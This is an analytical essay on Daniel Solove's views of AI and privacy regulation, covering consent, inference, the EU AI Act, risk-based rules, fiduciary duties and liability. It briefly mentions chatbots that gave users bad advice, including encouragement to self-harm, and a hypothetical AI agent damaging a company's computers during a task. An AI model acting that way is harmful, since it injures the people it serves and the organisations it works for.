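# Daniel Solove on AI regulation: the EU AI Act, US law and regulatory design

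## Daniel Solove, the laws he judges and his objection to individual control

Daniel J. Solove is an American legal scholar who teaches at George Washington University Law School and has written about privacy for some twenty-five years. His views on regulating artificial intelligence grow out of that work. He thinks AI mostly enlarges existing privacy problems that lawmakers were already handling badly. He explains his views most fully in *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy*, a 2025 article in the Florida Law Review, which he offers as a roadmap and not as a model law. The same year he published *On Privacy and Technology*, a short book for general readers, and he sums up its thesis as a demand that the law stop making individuals manage their own privacy. A newspaper version, *How to Maintain Our Privacy in the AI Age*, followed in the Wall Street Journal in June 2026. His recent Substack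 posts include *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (2026); *Tiger King vs. AI Tiger King* (2026), on how AI escapes rules that bind nearly everything else; and *How AI Relates to Privacy* (2026), a conversation about governing AI and privacy together.

Solove has a business interest in the subject. He founded TeachPrivacy, a company that sells privacy, cybersecurity and AI training to organizations, and IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, has identified him as the company's president and chief executive. More privacy law presumably means more customers, but that is as true of the kind of law he attacks as of the kind he wants. His business interest is therefore more relevant to how much regulation he favors than to which type he prefers.

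### The laws in question

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's general privacy law, adopted in 2016. When an organization relies on a person's consent, the person must give it by a clear act (opting in). People also have rights to see, correct, erase and move their data, to object to some uses and to challenge automated decisions. Organizations have duties too, such as collecting and keeping no more data than a purpose needs (data minimization) and studying the risks in writing (an impact assessment) when a use of data is likely to be highly risky.

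The EU AI Act is a newer, separate law built on risk-based regulation. It sorts AI systems into categories such as unacceptable, high and minimal risk, bans those in the first category and regulates the others more strictly the more harm they could do. Solove considers the focus on harm and risk a step in the right direction, but he has reservations.

In the United States, general privacy rules for business come from the states. California passed the first broad consumer privacy law in 2018. By November 2026, the CCIA (2026), a trade association of communications and technology firms, counted 23 states with comprehensive laws, four of them (Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont) new that year. In his guide to these laws on the TeachPrivacy blog, Solove stresses how alike they are. Nearly all let companies decide how to collect and use data as long as they publish a notice, and nearly all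 give people rights to access, correct and delete their data. Most also let people opt out of targeted advertising, profiling and the sale of data, and require companies to get a person's express agreement before using sensitive data such as health information. State attorneys general do most of the enforcement, fines are typically $5,000 to $10,000 per violation, and most of the laws do not let individuals sue.

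As of November 2026, Congress had never passed a general privacy statute. Federal law covers particular sectors, such as health records, finance and children's data online. Bills in 2022 and 2024 failed, partly over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Republicans introduced a third, the SECURE Data Act, in April 2026, and consent was disputed at its House hearing in June (Roll Call, *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing*, 2026). By September, an IAPP director interviewed for Quinlan's *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (2026) called the chance of any such law passing that year "vanishingly small". State laws are therefore the privacy laws that matter for most American companies, and Solove objects mainly to their design.

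### Why he thinks individual control fails

Solove calls this design the individual control model. The law leaves people to manage their own data through consent and rights, work he calls "privacy self-management". In the American version, known as notice and choice, a company posts a privacy notice, and anyone who does not opt out counts as having agreed. He grants that the GDPR's opt-in rule is "far superior", but it still depends on people making sensible decisions about data they mostly never see, which he thinks cannot work.

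Solove objects to individual control partly because it takes too much work. Hardly anyone reads privacy notices, and those who try struggle to understand them. He cites a 2008 estimate by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor that reading every notice one encounters would take more than 200 hours a year. A chatbot can now summarize a notice in seconds, so reading time is a weaker objection than it used to be. But thousands of companies hold data on any given person, who has to ask each one separately to access, correct or delete it. Getting one retailer to erase its records doesn't affect what the others hold.

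A universal opt-out mechanism, usually a browser setting, partly fixes this by sending the same refusal to every site a person visits, so one request replaces many. States disagree about whether companies must honor such signals, and *The State of Privacy* (2026), a comparison of state laws by the technology policy think tank ITIF, includes the mechanisms among the points of dispute. If every state required companies to honor these signals, much of the argument from volume would no longer apply, at least to opting out of sales and advertising. But the signal would not help a person who does not know whether refusing is wise.

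Solove's next point is that people don't know enough to make these decisions, which is a deeper problem because giving them more time wouldn't solve it. To decide whether to hand over data, a person has to judge what harm might result. When the data goes into an algorithm that makes decisions about people, judging the harm would take a data scientist's skills and a look at the data the company used to train the algorithm. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Daniel Solove on Privacy, Technology, and the Rule of Law*, Solove contrasted this with buying milk at the supermarket, where people look at the price and the brand but don't need to research the farm or learn about pasteurization, because food law has already dealt with the risk of poisoning.

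In an October 2026 essay, Solove argues that inference makes the problem worse. An inference is information about a person that the person never disclosed and that a company derives from other data. His main example comes from a 2012 New York Times article by Charles Duhigg. The retailer Target used an algorithm to identify pregnant customers from purchases such as unscented lotion, scent-free soap, cotton balls and vitamins. The shoppers knew they were telling Target what they bought, but not that this could reveal a pregnancy, and a notice listing "purchase history" among the data collected would not have told them. Solove calls consent given on those terms a "farce".

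He supports this with studies in which researchers used people's Facebook likes to infer their race correctly 95% of the time, their political party 85% and their drug use 65%. The drug use figure is low for a yes-or-no question, and it shows that many inferences will be wrong. Wrong inferences also undermine consent, because a person whom a company wrongly labels a drug user never agreed to that and may never find out about it. A harder problem, for companies as well as their customers, is that researchers keep finding new things that AI can infer, and a company cannot give honest notice of conclusions it does not yet know it will be able to draw.

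Solove's remaining objection would apply even to someone with unlimited time and expertise. Machine-learning systems find patterns across the records of millions of people and then treat each person according to whom she resembles. What a system concludes about her therefore depends on everybody else's data as much as on her own. Her right of access covers only her own records. The company cannot show her other people's records without violating their privacy, and she could not analyze them if it did. Even if she refuses consent and discloses nothing, companies can infer things about her from what others have disclosed. Here Solove draws on two other law professors, Alicia Solow-Niederman, who coined the phrase "inference economy", and Salomé Viljoen, who argues that data about one person is always partly data about others.

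His example is credit scoring. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law, requires the agencies that compile credit reports to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy and lets people dispute errors. If a woman's report includes a loan that belongs to a stranger with the same name, she can get it removed, which is a valuable right. But if every entry is correct and the scoring formula counts something against her that has little to do with whether she repays her debts, she can't contest it, because the Act gives her no rights over the scoring method. As long as an agency offers access and correction, it can keep judging people more or less as it likes.

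Credit scores long predate current AI systems, so the example supports Solove's claim that AI exposes faults that were already there. It doesn't show that rights cannot reach a method, if that is his claim, only that this statute's rights do not. His guide on the TeachPrivacy blog reports that a few states now go further for automated profiling. People there can question a result, learn the reason for it, review the data behind it and have the decision made again if the data was wrong. Learning the reason is a real gain over the credit rules. But the right to a new decision depends on an error in the data, so a person with an accurate file and a bad formula is little better off than under those rules. Even a right to challenge the formula would leave her to do it alone, when the system's workings are visible only in its effects on large numbers of people.

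Solove also objects that when the law gives people tools they cannot realistically use, everyone can then say that those who did not use them do not care about privacy. When California's privacy regulator told residents in a newspaper advertisement that "the ball is in your court", he objected, in a comment republished by the blog PogoWasRight, that the slogan leaves people with a job they are ill-equipped to do and sets them up to take the blame. He and his frequent co-author Woodrow Hartzog go further in an essay on Franz Kafka, whose abstract appears in *Solove and Hartzog on Kafka in the Age of AI* (2024). They predict that people will make bad privacy decisions even after regulators have cleaned up manipulative design, and that people given control over their data "will give it right back". This claim is bleaker than the others and needs more support, because someone who trades data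 for a useful free service may be making a mistake, or may simply value the service more than Solove and Hartzog would. The arguments from inference and collective data do not depend on which of these is true.

### The case for consent and rights

Many people disagree with him. *Privacy's Rights Trap*, a law review essay that attacks individual rights on much the same grounds as Solove, describes a "growing chorus" of scholars, privacy professionals and policymakers who think such rights work. It also finds that these rights were at the core of every privacy bill introduced in the United States over several years.

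The best argument for individual control is that people want different things, and consent lets each of them choose. One person is glad to have a pharmacy chain track her purchases in return for discounts, while another finds it intolerable. Dennis Hirsch, a law professor whom Solove cites with approval, acknowledges that the alternative "empowers public officials to make choices" about which practices are safe and consistent with social values. A reader who distrusts those officials has a reason to keep consent despite its defects. Solove's comparison with car safety offers a partial answer, since safety law sets a minimum and buyers still choose between safer and less safe cars above it. How much choice people kept would depend on where the law set the minimum, which is harder to settle for privacy than for brakes because people disagree about what counts as a privacy harm.

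Rights can also be useful when few people exercise them, and notices when few people read them. Daniel Susser, whose description of notice and choice Solove quotes, has argued that privacy disclosures are valuable even if consent is not. Regulators and journalists can check a company's conduct against its published notice. According to Bloomberg Government's *Data Deletion Rights Must Be a Priority in Privacy Legislation*, courts and regulators have made deletion the central privacy remedy in class-action settlements, but outside those settlements it depends on companies honoring individual requests.

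In a passage of his Wall Street Journal essay that a reader quoted under Schneier on Security's *Protecting Privacy in an AI Era* (2026), Solove recalls that the right to delete was once a nonstarter in the United States. Every state consumer privacy law now includes it, without controversy. A defender of rights could reasonably say that imperfect laws in 23 states are better than none, and Solove partly agrees. In another comment on PogoWasRight, from when nearly 20 states had such laws, he said he was glad they existed, "sort of", but doubted that most of them made much difference.

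His position is therefore milder than his language about farces suggests. Solove accepts that privacy rights can sometimes help, but he asks lawmakers to rely on them less. He credits the GDPR with moving beyond individual control by putting duties on organizations, though he thinks many of those duties mainly serve the rights, and he cites the law professor Ari Waldman's finding that companies often carry them out in a hollow, "symbolic" way. He also writes that AI harms particular people, who should be able to get redress. The person with a stranger's loan on her credit report still needs a right to have it removed. He wants companies to carry the rest of the burden, under duties and liability that apply whether or not she complains.

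## The EU AI Act and whether AI needs a law of its own

The EU AI Act puts most of its burden on companies and applies without anyone having to read a notice or file a request, so it avoids the main fault Solove finds in privacy law. In his 2025 article, Solove welcomes the Act's focus on harm and risk and thinks privacy law should adopt the same focus, whether or not a company uses AI. Privacy law already does this to a small extent, through the GDPR's impact assessments and similar requirements for profiling in many American states.

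Solove praises the Act's general approach, but most of what he says next is about difficulties that any such law would face. He leaves lawmakers to balance them. The Act, which the EU amended in July 2026, handles some of these difficulties much better than others.

### How the Act handles the difficulties he raises

Most laws of this type have companies assess the risks of their own systems, which Solove compares to asking a fox how much danger the chickens are in. The EU AI Act also relies mostly on self-assessment. Its Annex III lists uses of AI in sensitive areas such as employment, education, policing, migration and access to essential services, and systems for those uses normally count as high-risk. But under Article 6, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints with the latest changes, a provider can conclude that its own system poses no significant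 risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider can't do this if the system profiles people.

A provider that accepts the high-risk label usually also checks its own compliance. It declares "on its sole responsibility" that the system meets the requirements, under the procedure in INNOQ's *Annex VI*. Outside bodies check some biometric systems, as well as AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. An independent expert may therefore examine the software in a heart monitor, while the maker of a program that ranks job applicants examines its own. That is nearly the reverse of what someone mainly worried about privacy and unfair decisions would want. The European Commission can extend outside checks to more uses, though Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* shows that it must consider how well self-checking works and whether enough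 outside assessors exist. Fines also give providers some reason to be honest. EduVerse's *Artificial Intelligence Act* puts the maximum for most breaches at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Solove is also unsure who should see the assessments. If companies can keep them private, they may do a cursory job and then ignore the result. If companies have to share the assessments, they may write them as public relations. Most laws don't require sharing, although California's makes companies submit risk assessments to regulators. Under the Act, a provider that exempts its system from the high-risk rules must write down its reasons before release and hand them over if an authority asks. It must also register the system in an EU database, although Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* reports that it now has to supply less information. This seems a sensible compromise, since regulators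 can find out which companies have exempted themselves and demand an explanation, but it depends on regulators asking.

Timing is another problem. Reviewing systems before release makes companies wait and the law more like licensing, but if regulators review them afterward, the harm may already have happened. The Act requires providers to test a high-risk system before release and to keep managing its risks for as long as it is in use. It avoids most of the delay of licensing only because providers of the typical Annex III system assess it themselves, without needing an official's approval. Solove lists self-assessment and timing as separate issues, but they are largely one trade-off, because requiring an independent body to do the assessment would bring back the delay.

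General-purpose systems are the hardest case. The maker of a hiring program knows how people will use it, but the developer of a chatbot can't list every use, and Solove cites scholars who think it nearly impossible to assess such a system's risks meaningfully. To deal with this problem, Parliament and the Council added a chapter on general-purpose models to the Commission's 2021 proposal, which sorted AI systems by risk. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, that chapter regulates models by their capabilities. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, and the Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. That threshold is easy to apply but reveals little about how people will use the model.

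The 2026 amendments contain a more promising answer. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban, which took effect on December 2, 2026, also covers general image generators if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Lawmakers chose two serious harms and required providers to take reasonable steps against them, so they did not have to assess every use of an image generator. This method works only for harms that somebody has already noticed, but it is much easier to apply than a general assessment of everything a model might do.

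Nobody yet knows how well the high-risk rules will work, because the amendments postponed them until December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act relies heavily on technical standards from private European bodies, which by October 2026 had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. Much depends on the remaining standards. Article 9, for example, requires that the risk left over after all safeguards "is judged to be acceptable", without stating how much risk is acceptable.

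### Rights, risk and redress

Some critics think the EU was wrong to base the AI Act on risk. Leufer and Hidvegi (2024), in *The Pitfalls of the European Union’s Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, argue that the Act is less able to protect human rights because it moves away from the GDPR's rights-based approach. Both have worked on AI policy for Access Now, a digital rights group.

Ebers (2024), by contrast, argues in *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that risk is the right basis for regulating AI, but that much of the Act isn't really based on it. A truly risk-based law would weigh a system's benefits against its dangers, base its categories on evidence and judge each system by what it does. EU lawmakers instead negotiated a fixed list of high-risk uses, with little evidence of harm to support it. Ebers gives the example of medicine, where an AI system that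 nobody can fully explain may be more accurate than one that doctors can follow. EU medical device law lets a manufacturer show that the benefit outweighs the risk, but it is unclear whether the AI Act does.

The European arm of CCIA, the technology trade association, supported Ebers's paper, and its members would presumably welcome his complaints about over-regulation. But he also objects to gaps in the Act, such as its exclusion of military AI. Part of his case is overstated, because the Commission must consider benefits when it adds uses to Annex III, though only as one factor among many.

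Ebers agrees with much of what critics of risk-based regulation say about rights. An act either violates a fundamental right or it doesn't, so he doubts that regulators can rank violations on a scale as they would rank the chances of a machine failing. Risk analysis also tends to focus on society as a whole, so a good average can hide severe harm to a few people.

Solove's criticism of privacy rights doesn't answer this argument, because it concerns a different kind of right. He thinks privacy law relies too much on rights that do nothing until somebody uses them, such as the right to delete one's data. A right not to suffer discrimination limits what other people may do, whether or not anyone invokes it. Leufer and Hidvegi could accept everything he says about deletion requests and still want firm limits of this kind. So could Solove, who wants the law to impose duties on companies. The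 disagreement is over whether a company may ever defend a violation by pointing to its low probability or its benefits to others, and Solove's qualified approval of risk-based law doesn't settle that.

Solove addresses a related concern from Margot Kaminski, a law professor, who writes that risk regulation often deals poorly with harms that are individual, disputed and hard to quantify. In the New York Times article about Target's pregnancy predictions, for example, a father complained about the baby-product advertisements his teenage daughter was getting, and later learned that she was pregnant. Nobody lost any money, people will disagree about how serious the harm was, and it would barely affect a risk assessment covering millions of customers. Solove replies that relying less on individual control doesn't mean leaving individuals unprotected, and that a risk-based law must include redress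 for them.

The Act does badly by that standard. Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, find no individual right of redress in it, although concern for individual rights was supposedly a large part of its purpose. They connect this to the Act's origins in product safety law, whose institutions monitor goods on the market and don't hear cases about fundamental rights. People can complain to a market authority and get an explanation of some decisions made with Annex III systems. The GDPR still applies to personal data, and it lets people complain to a data protection authority and sue that authority if its answer is unsatisfactory. A job applicant rejected by a faulty hiring program may therefore be able to learn why under the AI Act, but would have to seek compensation under other laws.

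### AI exceptionalism

The Act is a separate law for AI, and Solove is wary of relying on such laws. He warns against "AI exceptionalism", his term for treating AI as so special that people don't recognize its privacy problems as stronger forms of old ones. (In 2026 he also began using the phrase to describe AI's escape from ordinary legal rules.) One of his examples is Clearview AI, which built a face recognition tool from billions of photos taken from social media and other websites without asking. Companies were copying data from websites in bulk long before today's AI, but AI gives them much more reason to do it. A law that applies only once somebody builds an AI system can't prevent the copying of photos that happens before then.

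Solove concludes that lawmakers should not assume privacy law has these problems under control and needs only some AI rules on top. He compares this to adding a storey to a building with a bad foundation. In a 2024 essay for IAPP, he compared AI-only laws to pulling weeds and leaving the roots.

Yet Solove declines to say whether lawmakers should pass new statutes or amend old ones. In the 2024 essay he wanted them to fix privacy law as well as pass AI laws, and in the 2025 article he cares only that they understand the full range of problems. The choice doesn't always matter, since a duty to collect no more data than necessary can have the same effect in a privacy statute or an AI statute. But a separate law brings separate definitions, regulators and deadlines, which make compliance harder. Ebers points out that the GDPR and the AI Act set different requirements for transparency and for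 human involvement in automated decisions, and companies have to satisfy both.

Solove partly agrees with Judge Frank Easterbrook, who argued in 1996 that the internet needed its own body of law no more than horses did. A technology that affects nearly every area of life is a poor subject for a hurried special law. But Solove doesn't accept the whole argument, because he thinks AI has features that need special attention.

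### Inference as a test case

Inference is Solove's best evidence that privacy law itself needs repair. Target's pregnancy predictions show how inference undermines consent, and Solove's October 2026 essay argues that it also creates a problem for sensitive data. Many privacy laws protect information such as health or religion more strictly than other data, but AI can now infer it from data that looks harmless. It can infer religion from what people eat and wear, or health from groceries and fitness records. Researchers have used women's Facebook activity to estimate their chances of postpartum depression. An overview of 327 studies listed income, politics and sexual orientation among the many things researchers have inferred.

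Solove says this creates a dilemma for privacy laws, whether or not they recognize inferences. If a law ignores inferences, a company that needs a woman's express agreement to ask about pregnancy can instead infer it from her shopping records. If a law treats data as sensitive whenever it could reveal something sensitive, then a lotion purchase is health data, nearly everything else is sensitive too, and companies must seek express agreement for almost all of it. People would face many more of the consent requests that he already thinks they can't handle.

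To avoid this dilemma, Solove proposed in 2024 that the law regulate how companies use data, and the resulting harm and risk, instead of listing types of sensitive data. A company that predicted pregnancies to send coupons would then face different rules from one that did so to avoid hiring pregnant women. This looks better than either of the dilemma's two options, but someone would still have to decide whether the coupons are harmful, and the father's complaint suggests that people would disagree.

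Target's program for predicting pregnancy dates from before 2012, and if a separate AI law regulated such inferences, a company could argue that its statistics didn't count as AI. The EU's definition of an AI system is broad enough to make that argument difficult. Ebers objects to the breadth because it puts simple, predictable software under the same rules as machine learning. For inference, though, breadth is an advantage, because exposing a woman's pregnancy does her the same harm whether a company uses machine learning or an older formula.

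The Act probably wouldn't cover a program like Target's anyway. It always treats profiling as high-risk when the system is used for a purpose listed in Annex III, but advertising baby products is not on that list. In Europe, the GDPR would have to deal with such a program, and it relies on consent and rights. Solove's warning that a general AI law may leave many privacy problems unaddressed seems right here.

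### Who should make the rules

Eric Goldman, a law professor, opposes using privacy law for this work. In a 2023 blog post that Solove quotes, he objects to privacy experts making policy on topics "outside their swimlanes", where he says their lack of expertise will lead to serious and avoidable errors. Solove's roadmap is open to this objection because it covers discrimination, deception, manipulation and the effect of automated decisions on human agency. An expert on data protection may know little about employment discrimination, for example.

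Solove responds that properly designed privacy law would go a long way toward solving AI's privacy problems. This addresses what the law can cover, but Goldman's complaint is about who knows enough to write it. The complaint is much weaker for inference, because privacy experts study how companies collect personal data and what they derive from it. It is also unclear who would do better, since AI specialists have no particular training in discrimination law either.

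Andrew Tutt proposes a new agency in *An FDA for Algorithms*, a 2017 article that Solove cites. His model is the US Food and Drug Administration, which reviews new drugs before companies may sell them. An expert agency would partly address Goldman's worry about competence, and it would take risk assessment away from the companies being regulated. It would also bring the waiting periods that Solove fears. Drugs have defined uses that a regulator can test in trials, but general-purpose models don't, so the comparison is weakest for the systems that now matter most. Alicia Solow-Niederman, whom Solove also cites, doubts that a single agency could keep up with a technology that changes so fast and touches so many fields. The EU has partly centralized its oversight. Its AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending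 the AI Act* reports that the 2026 amendments extended the office's reach to some of the systems those developers build on their models. National authorities oversee most of the rest.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, shares Solove's view that AI raises old problems but rejects his call for reform. He argues that the common law (general rules on injury, fraud, contract and other matters, which judges develop case by case) can handle AI mostly as it stands, that legislators can't predict where a new technology will go, and that large companies will end up shaping any rules legislators write. The AI Act's late chapter on general-purpose models and its missing standards give him some support. Inference is a harder case for him. If a company deduces that a customer is pregnant, tells nobody and merely changes the advertisements she sees, it is difficult to say which traditional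 legal wrong it has committed. Solove and Dickinson disagree about whether the old law was any good, and on inference Solove has the stronger argument.

### How far AI continues older practices

Solove's premise is that AI differs from earlier data processing in having more data, more computing power and better analysis. His 2025 article supports this partly with a modest description of AI as technology that recognizes patterns and gets better at routine tasks. That description is out of date, since by late 2026 AI systems write complex software and carry out long tasks as agents with little supervision. But his argument about privacy doesn't depend on that description. A company that uses an advanced model to profile its customers still collects their data and draws conclusions from it, and the customers have the same reasons to object as Target's did.

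The premise is less convincing where AI has changed who can do these things. Target needed millions of purchase records and a staff of analysts. Today someone can paste a stranger's public posts into a chatbot and ask what they suggest about his health. The kind of inference is the same, but the person making it may be a neighbor or an employer with no database, and duties on companies that hold customer records won't apply to him. The chatbot's developer may be the only company able to prevent it, which is a reason to write at least some rules for AI developers.

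Fake intimate images are an even harder case for the premise. Making one may require only an ordinary photo, and the result reveals no true fact about the victim, so there is nothing to correct and no leaked secret. Solove does count malicious AI-generated content among the privacy problems, and people were faking photographs long before AI. But EU lawmakers, who already had the GDPR, saw an "urgent need" for an explicit ban and put it in the AI Act. A rule specific to AI seems justified here, even if one accepts most of what Solove says about continuity. He allows that AI has some problems of its own, so he would have little reason to object.

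AI agents may cause harms that have nothing to do with personal data. For example, better privacy law wouldn't prevent an agent from damaging a company's computers while carrying out a task. Solove limits his warning about exceptionalism to privacy, so it gives no reason to oppose a separate law on the safety of these agents.

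## Duties and liability compared with procedures and consent

Most privacy laws regulate automated decisions through procedural requirements. A company may have to tell people that it uses an algorithm, let them opt out, or have an employee review the result. Solove calls these requirements helpful but insufficient, because a company can meet them all and still make an unfair decision. He wants the law to add substantive duties, which concern the decision itself and the harm it causes.

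### Why he finds procedure insufficient

Solove considers the GDPR the most robust law on automated decisions, but he thinks its main provision on them, Article 22, is too narrow. The article gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing when the effects are legal or similarly significant. If a company relies on an exception, such as explicit consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Many decisions now combine human and machine judgment, so Solove would apply the rules wherever automation plays a material role. He understands why lawmakers wrote "solely", since without it the article might apply whenever someone briefly consulted a statistic before deciding.

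Broader coverage would have limited benefit, because the article's main remedy is to bring in a person, and these mixed decisions already involve one. Solove cites Ben Green, who studies human oversight of government algorithms and concludes that people rely too much on automated advice. The GDPR doesn't say how a reviewer should examine a machine's result. In *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case, a program called COMPAS had rated a defendant as likely to reoffend, and he objected that the rating came from data about other people. The state supreme court rejected his challenge, noting that the judge didn't have to follow the rating, although the judge had relied on it.

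Deferring to an algorithm isn't always a mistake. Cass Sunstein, whom Solove also quotes, argues that algorithms can reduce errors and unequal treatment, and a reviewer does no harm by deferring to an algorithm that decides better than she would. Green's work shows that human review is a weak safeguard, but it doesn't show that automated decisions are worse than human ones. Solove responds that some managers will depart from a common prejudice, which is often how social change starts, while a biased program applies the same prejudice to everyone it scores.

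Solove has similar doubts about transparency. COMPAS's developer refused to explain its method, citing trade secrets, but even a full explanation would have told the defendant how the program reached its rating without making the rating fair. He also could not have used a right to correct false data, since nobody can disprove a prediction about a crime that hasn't happened. Solove still wants companies to disclose details about their training data and let outside experts examine their algorithms, while most American state laws offer little more than an opt-out.

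He also wants to keep companies' internal governance, such as privacy officers, written policies and impact assessments, as long as there are also independent audits. Ari Waldman is harsher, arguing that assessments and paper trails leave in place a social and political system that treats the spread of algorithmic decisions as good despite their errors and harms. He wants regulators and independent academics to audit the code for "adherence to social values". This would be much more demanding than checking for errors, and would require someone to choose the values.

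Solove's view of internal governance is unclear. His 2025 article says these mechanisms have "proven effective" for privacy, but in *Enforcing Privacy Law*, his February testimony to Vermont legislators, Solove (2026) cites "countless studies" showing poor compliance. Both could be true if internal governance works only at companies that expect consequences for ignoring it. That would make penalties and lawsuits more important than the design of the procedures.

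### An invented hiring example

Suppose a company gets 1,000 applications for one job. A program scores the applicants and marks down anyone who has spent more than a year out of work. A manager glances at the ranking and interviews the top ten. A well-qualified woman who took three years off to raise a child ranks 400th and hears nothing more.

To use Article 22, she would first have to show that the decision was solely automated, and the company would point to the manager's involvement. She would have a decent reply, because European regulators don't accept token human involvement, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Solove's account therefore makes the article look somewhat weaker than it is. But if she won, a person would reconsider her application and might defer to the score, and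 Article 22 wouldn't make the company fix the program.

Most state privacy laws outside California don't cover job applicants. If her state's law did, and its opt-out right applied to this program, the company would have to let her refuse automated scoring, and presumably someone would then read her application. She would have to choose without knowing whether the program favored people like her. If she opted out, the program would still mark down everyone else with a gap in their employment.

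A duty to avoid unreasonable harm would require the company to test the program, notice that it screens out many mothers, and ask whether time away from work predicts performance in this job. If it doesn't, the company would have to remove that factor or stop using the program, even if no applicant ever complained, and the manager's glance would not be a defense.

American discrimination law already imposes a similar duty on employers whose methods disproportionately exclude women. A broader duty would matter most for traits that discrimination law doesn't protect. Solove imagines an algorithm that links eye color to poor job performance and so creates a new disadvantaged group. But nearly all job applicants are rejected, so courts would need a test for when a rejection is an unreasonable harm. The test would have to separate criteria that look arbitrary, such as eye color, from those that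 may be sensible, such as recent experience in a fast-changing trade.

Causation is also hard to prove. The woman can't easily show that she would have got the job, since 999 other people wanted it. Showing that the program kept mothers as a group out of the interviews would be much easier, and a regulator or a group lawsuit could do that better than she could alone.

### The measures he proposes

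In a June 2026 Wall Street Journal essay, Solove argues that the law should hold companies accountable for their actions, much as it does food and drug companies. According to a summary on Schneier on Security, he proposes five measures: rigorous data minimization, fiduciary duties, liability for negligent or reckless design, liability for algorithms that cause harm, and review of technologies by multiple stakeholders. Solove's other writings help explain what each would involve.

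**Data minimization.** *Data Minimization's Wolf Problem* (2026) describes several benefits of limiting what companies collect and use. People face fewer unexpected uses of their data, thieves find less to steal in a breach, and the company has fewer chances to misuse what it holds. Under this duty, the employer in the example could not collect applicants' social media posts in case they proved useful. The duty is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model, and Solove cites scholars who think it nearly impossible to limit training data to a purpose when the model has no particular one. His 2025 article warns that strict enforcement of some laws could leave AI without enough data, and that a middle ground will be hard to find.

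Minimization also can't stop a company from making inferences from the data it legitimately needs, as a commenter on Schneier on Security pointed out. Solove's 2024 proposal to regulate data by use, harm and risk would help with this. An employer can harmlessly use the employment dates on a résumé to check a reference, but a program can also use them to screen out mothers. His proposal would restrict only the second use.

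Companies would lose some certainty, since a list of sensitive data is easier to follow than a judgment about harm. American Action Forum's *A Primer on Data Privacy Enforcement Options* warns that an overly broad definition of harm could deter innovation by leaving companies unsure of their obligations. This worry is reasonable, and regulators could reduce it by publishing examples of acceptable and unacceptable uses. But as Solove argues, lists of sensitive data have also become less certain, because sensitive facts can be inferred from other data.

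**Fiduciary duties.** An information fiduciary owes loyalty and care to the people whose data it holds, as a doctor does to a patient. Solove proposed such duties in a 2004 book, three years after the Canadian scholar Ian Kerr suggested that some online services already had fiduciary relationships with their users. In January 2026, Solove applied the idea to AI companies in TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties*, responding to law professor Nita Farahany's observation that a doctor has a fiduciary duty to patients and ChatGPT doesn't. OpenAI and Anthropic had just launched features that analyze medical records and give personal medical advice. Solove thinks fiduciary duties are especially needed when people use AI for healthcare or therapy.

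A duty of loyalty would require a company to act in its users' best interests. A duty of confidentiality would restrict what it does with their secrets, and a duty of disclosure would make it reveal conflicts of interest. Solove also stresses that fiduciary law can make outsiders liable for inducing a breach, a feature he thinks scholars have neglected. In a 1965 case, a federal court in Ohio held an insurance company liable for getting a doctor to betray a patient's confidence. Solove suggests that companies that buy or scrape personal data could face similar liability.

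The idea has many academic critics. In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, Tuch describes two of their objections: corporate law makes companies put shareholders before consumers, and large technology companies are too self-interested to be loyal. The first seems weak, since American investment advisers are often companies with shareholders and still owe their clients duties of loyalty. The second is more serious because a company that makes its money by exploiting user data would have to change its business to comply, though Solove would regard that as a reason to impose the duty.

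Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, gives a different reason why the idea never took hold in law. Social networks and other platforms lack the defined purpose, delegation by users and vulnerability based on trust that fiduciary law requires. But AI systems that companies market as advisors, therapists or companions encourage this kind of trust. Marks would therefore look at how a company markets and designs its system and how users rely on it. Any duties would fall on the company that offers the system to users, and it couldn't disclaim them in its terms of service.

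This case is narrower and more convincing than Solove's, which would extend fiduciary duties to any powerful organization that holds personal data, including government agencies. Someone who confides in a therapy chatbot trusts it, but the woman in the hiring example has not placed that kind of trust in the employer, whose interests openly differ from hers, so she needs a different kind of protection.

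**Liability for negligent or reckless design.** A company designs a product negligently if it fails to take reasonable care, and recklessly if it consciously ignores a serious risk. Solove thinks regulation must address design because, as he writes on TeachPrivacy, design controls how people behave and how much data they disclose. His TeachPrivacy review of Woodrow Hartzog's book *Privacy's Blueprint* describes others' objection that such rules interfere too early and that the law should wait for harm to occur. He sides with Hartzog, who favors regulating design.

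Liability for careless design partly meets the objection, since nobody has to approve the design in advance. Solove mentions suicides by people who had used chatbots as therapists and received bad advice, even encouragement to harm themselves. A court could ask whether the developer tested for this danger and could have built a safer chatbot at a reasonable cost. Even Dickinson, who would leave AI mostly to the common law, might accept much of this, because negligence is one of its oldest doctrines.

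Schneier's summary lists liability for harmful algorithms separately from careless design and mentions no requirement of fault. It leaves open whether a careful company would have to pay when its algorithm causes harm, and who pays when one company develops a system and another uses it. Solove says on TeachPrivacy that the law should hold both "the creators and users of technology accountable". This makes sense in the hiring example, where the developer knows how the program works and the employer knows what it's hiring for. If both face liability, the employer has a reason to demand evidence of testing and the developer has a reason to supply it. The case for holding the developer liable is weaker when a user deliberately gets around the developer's safeguards.

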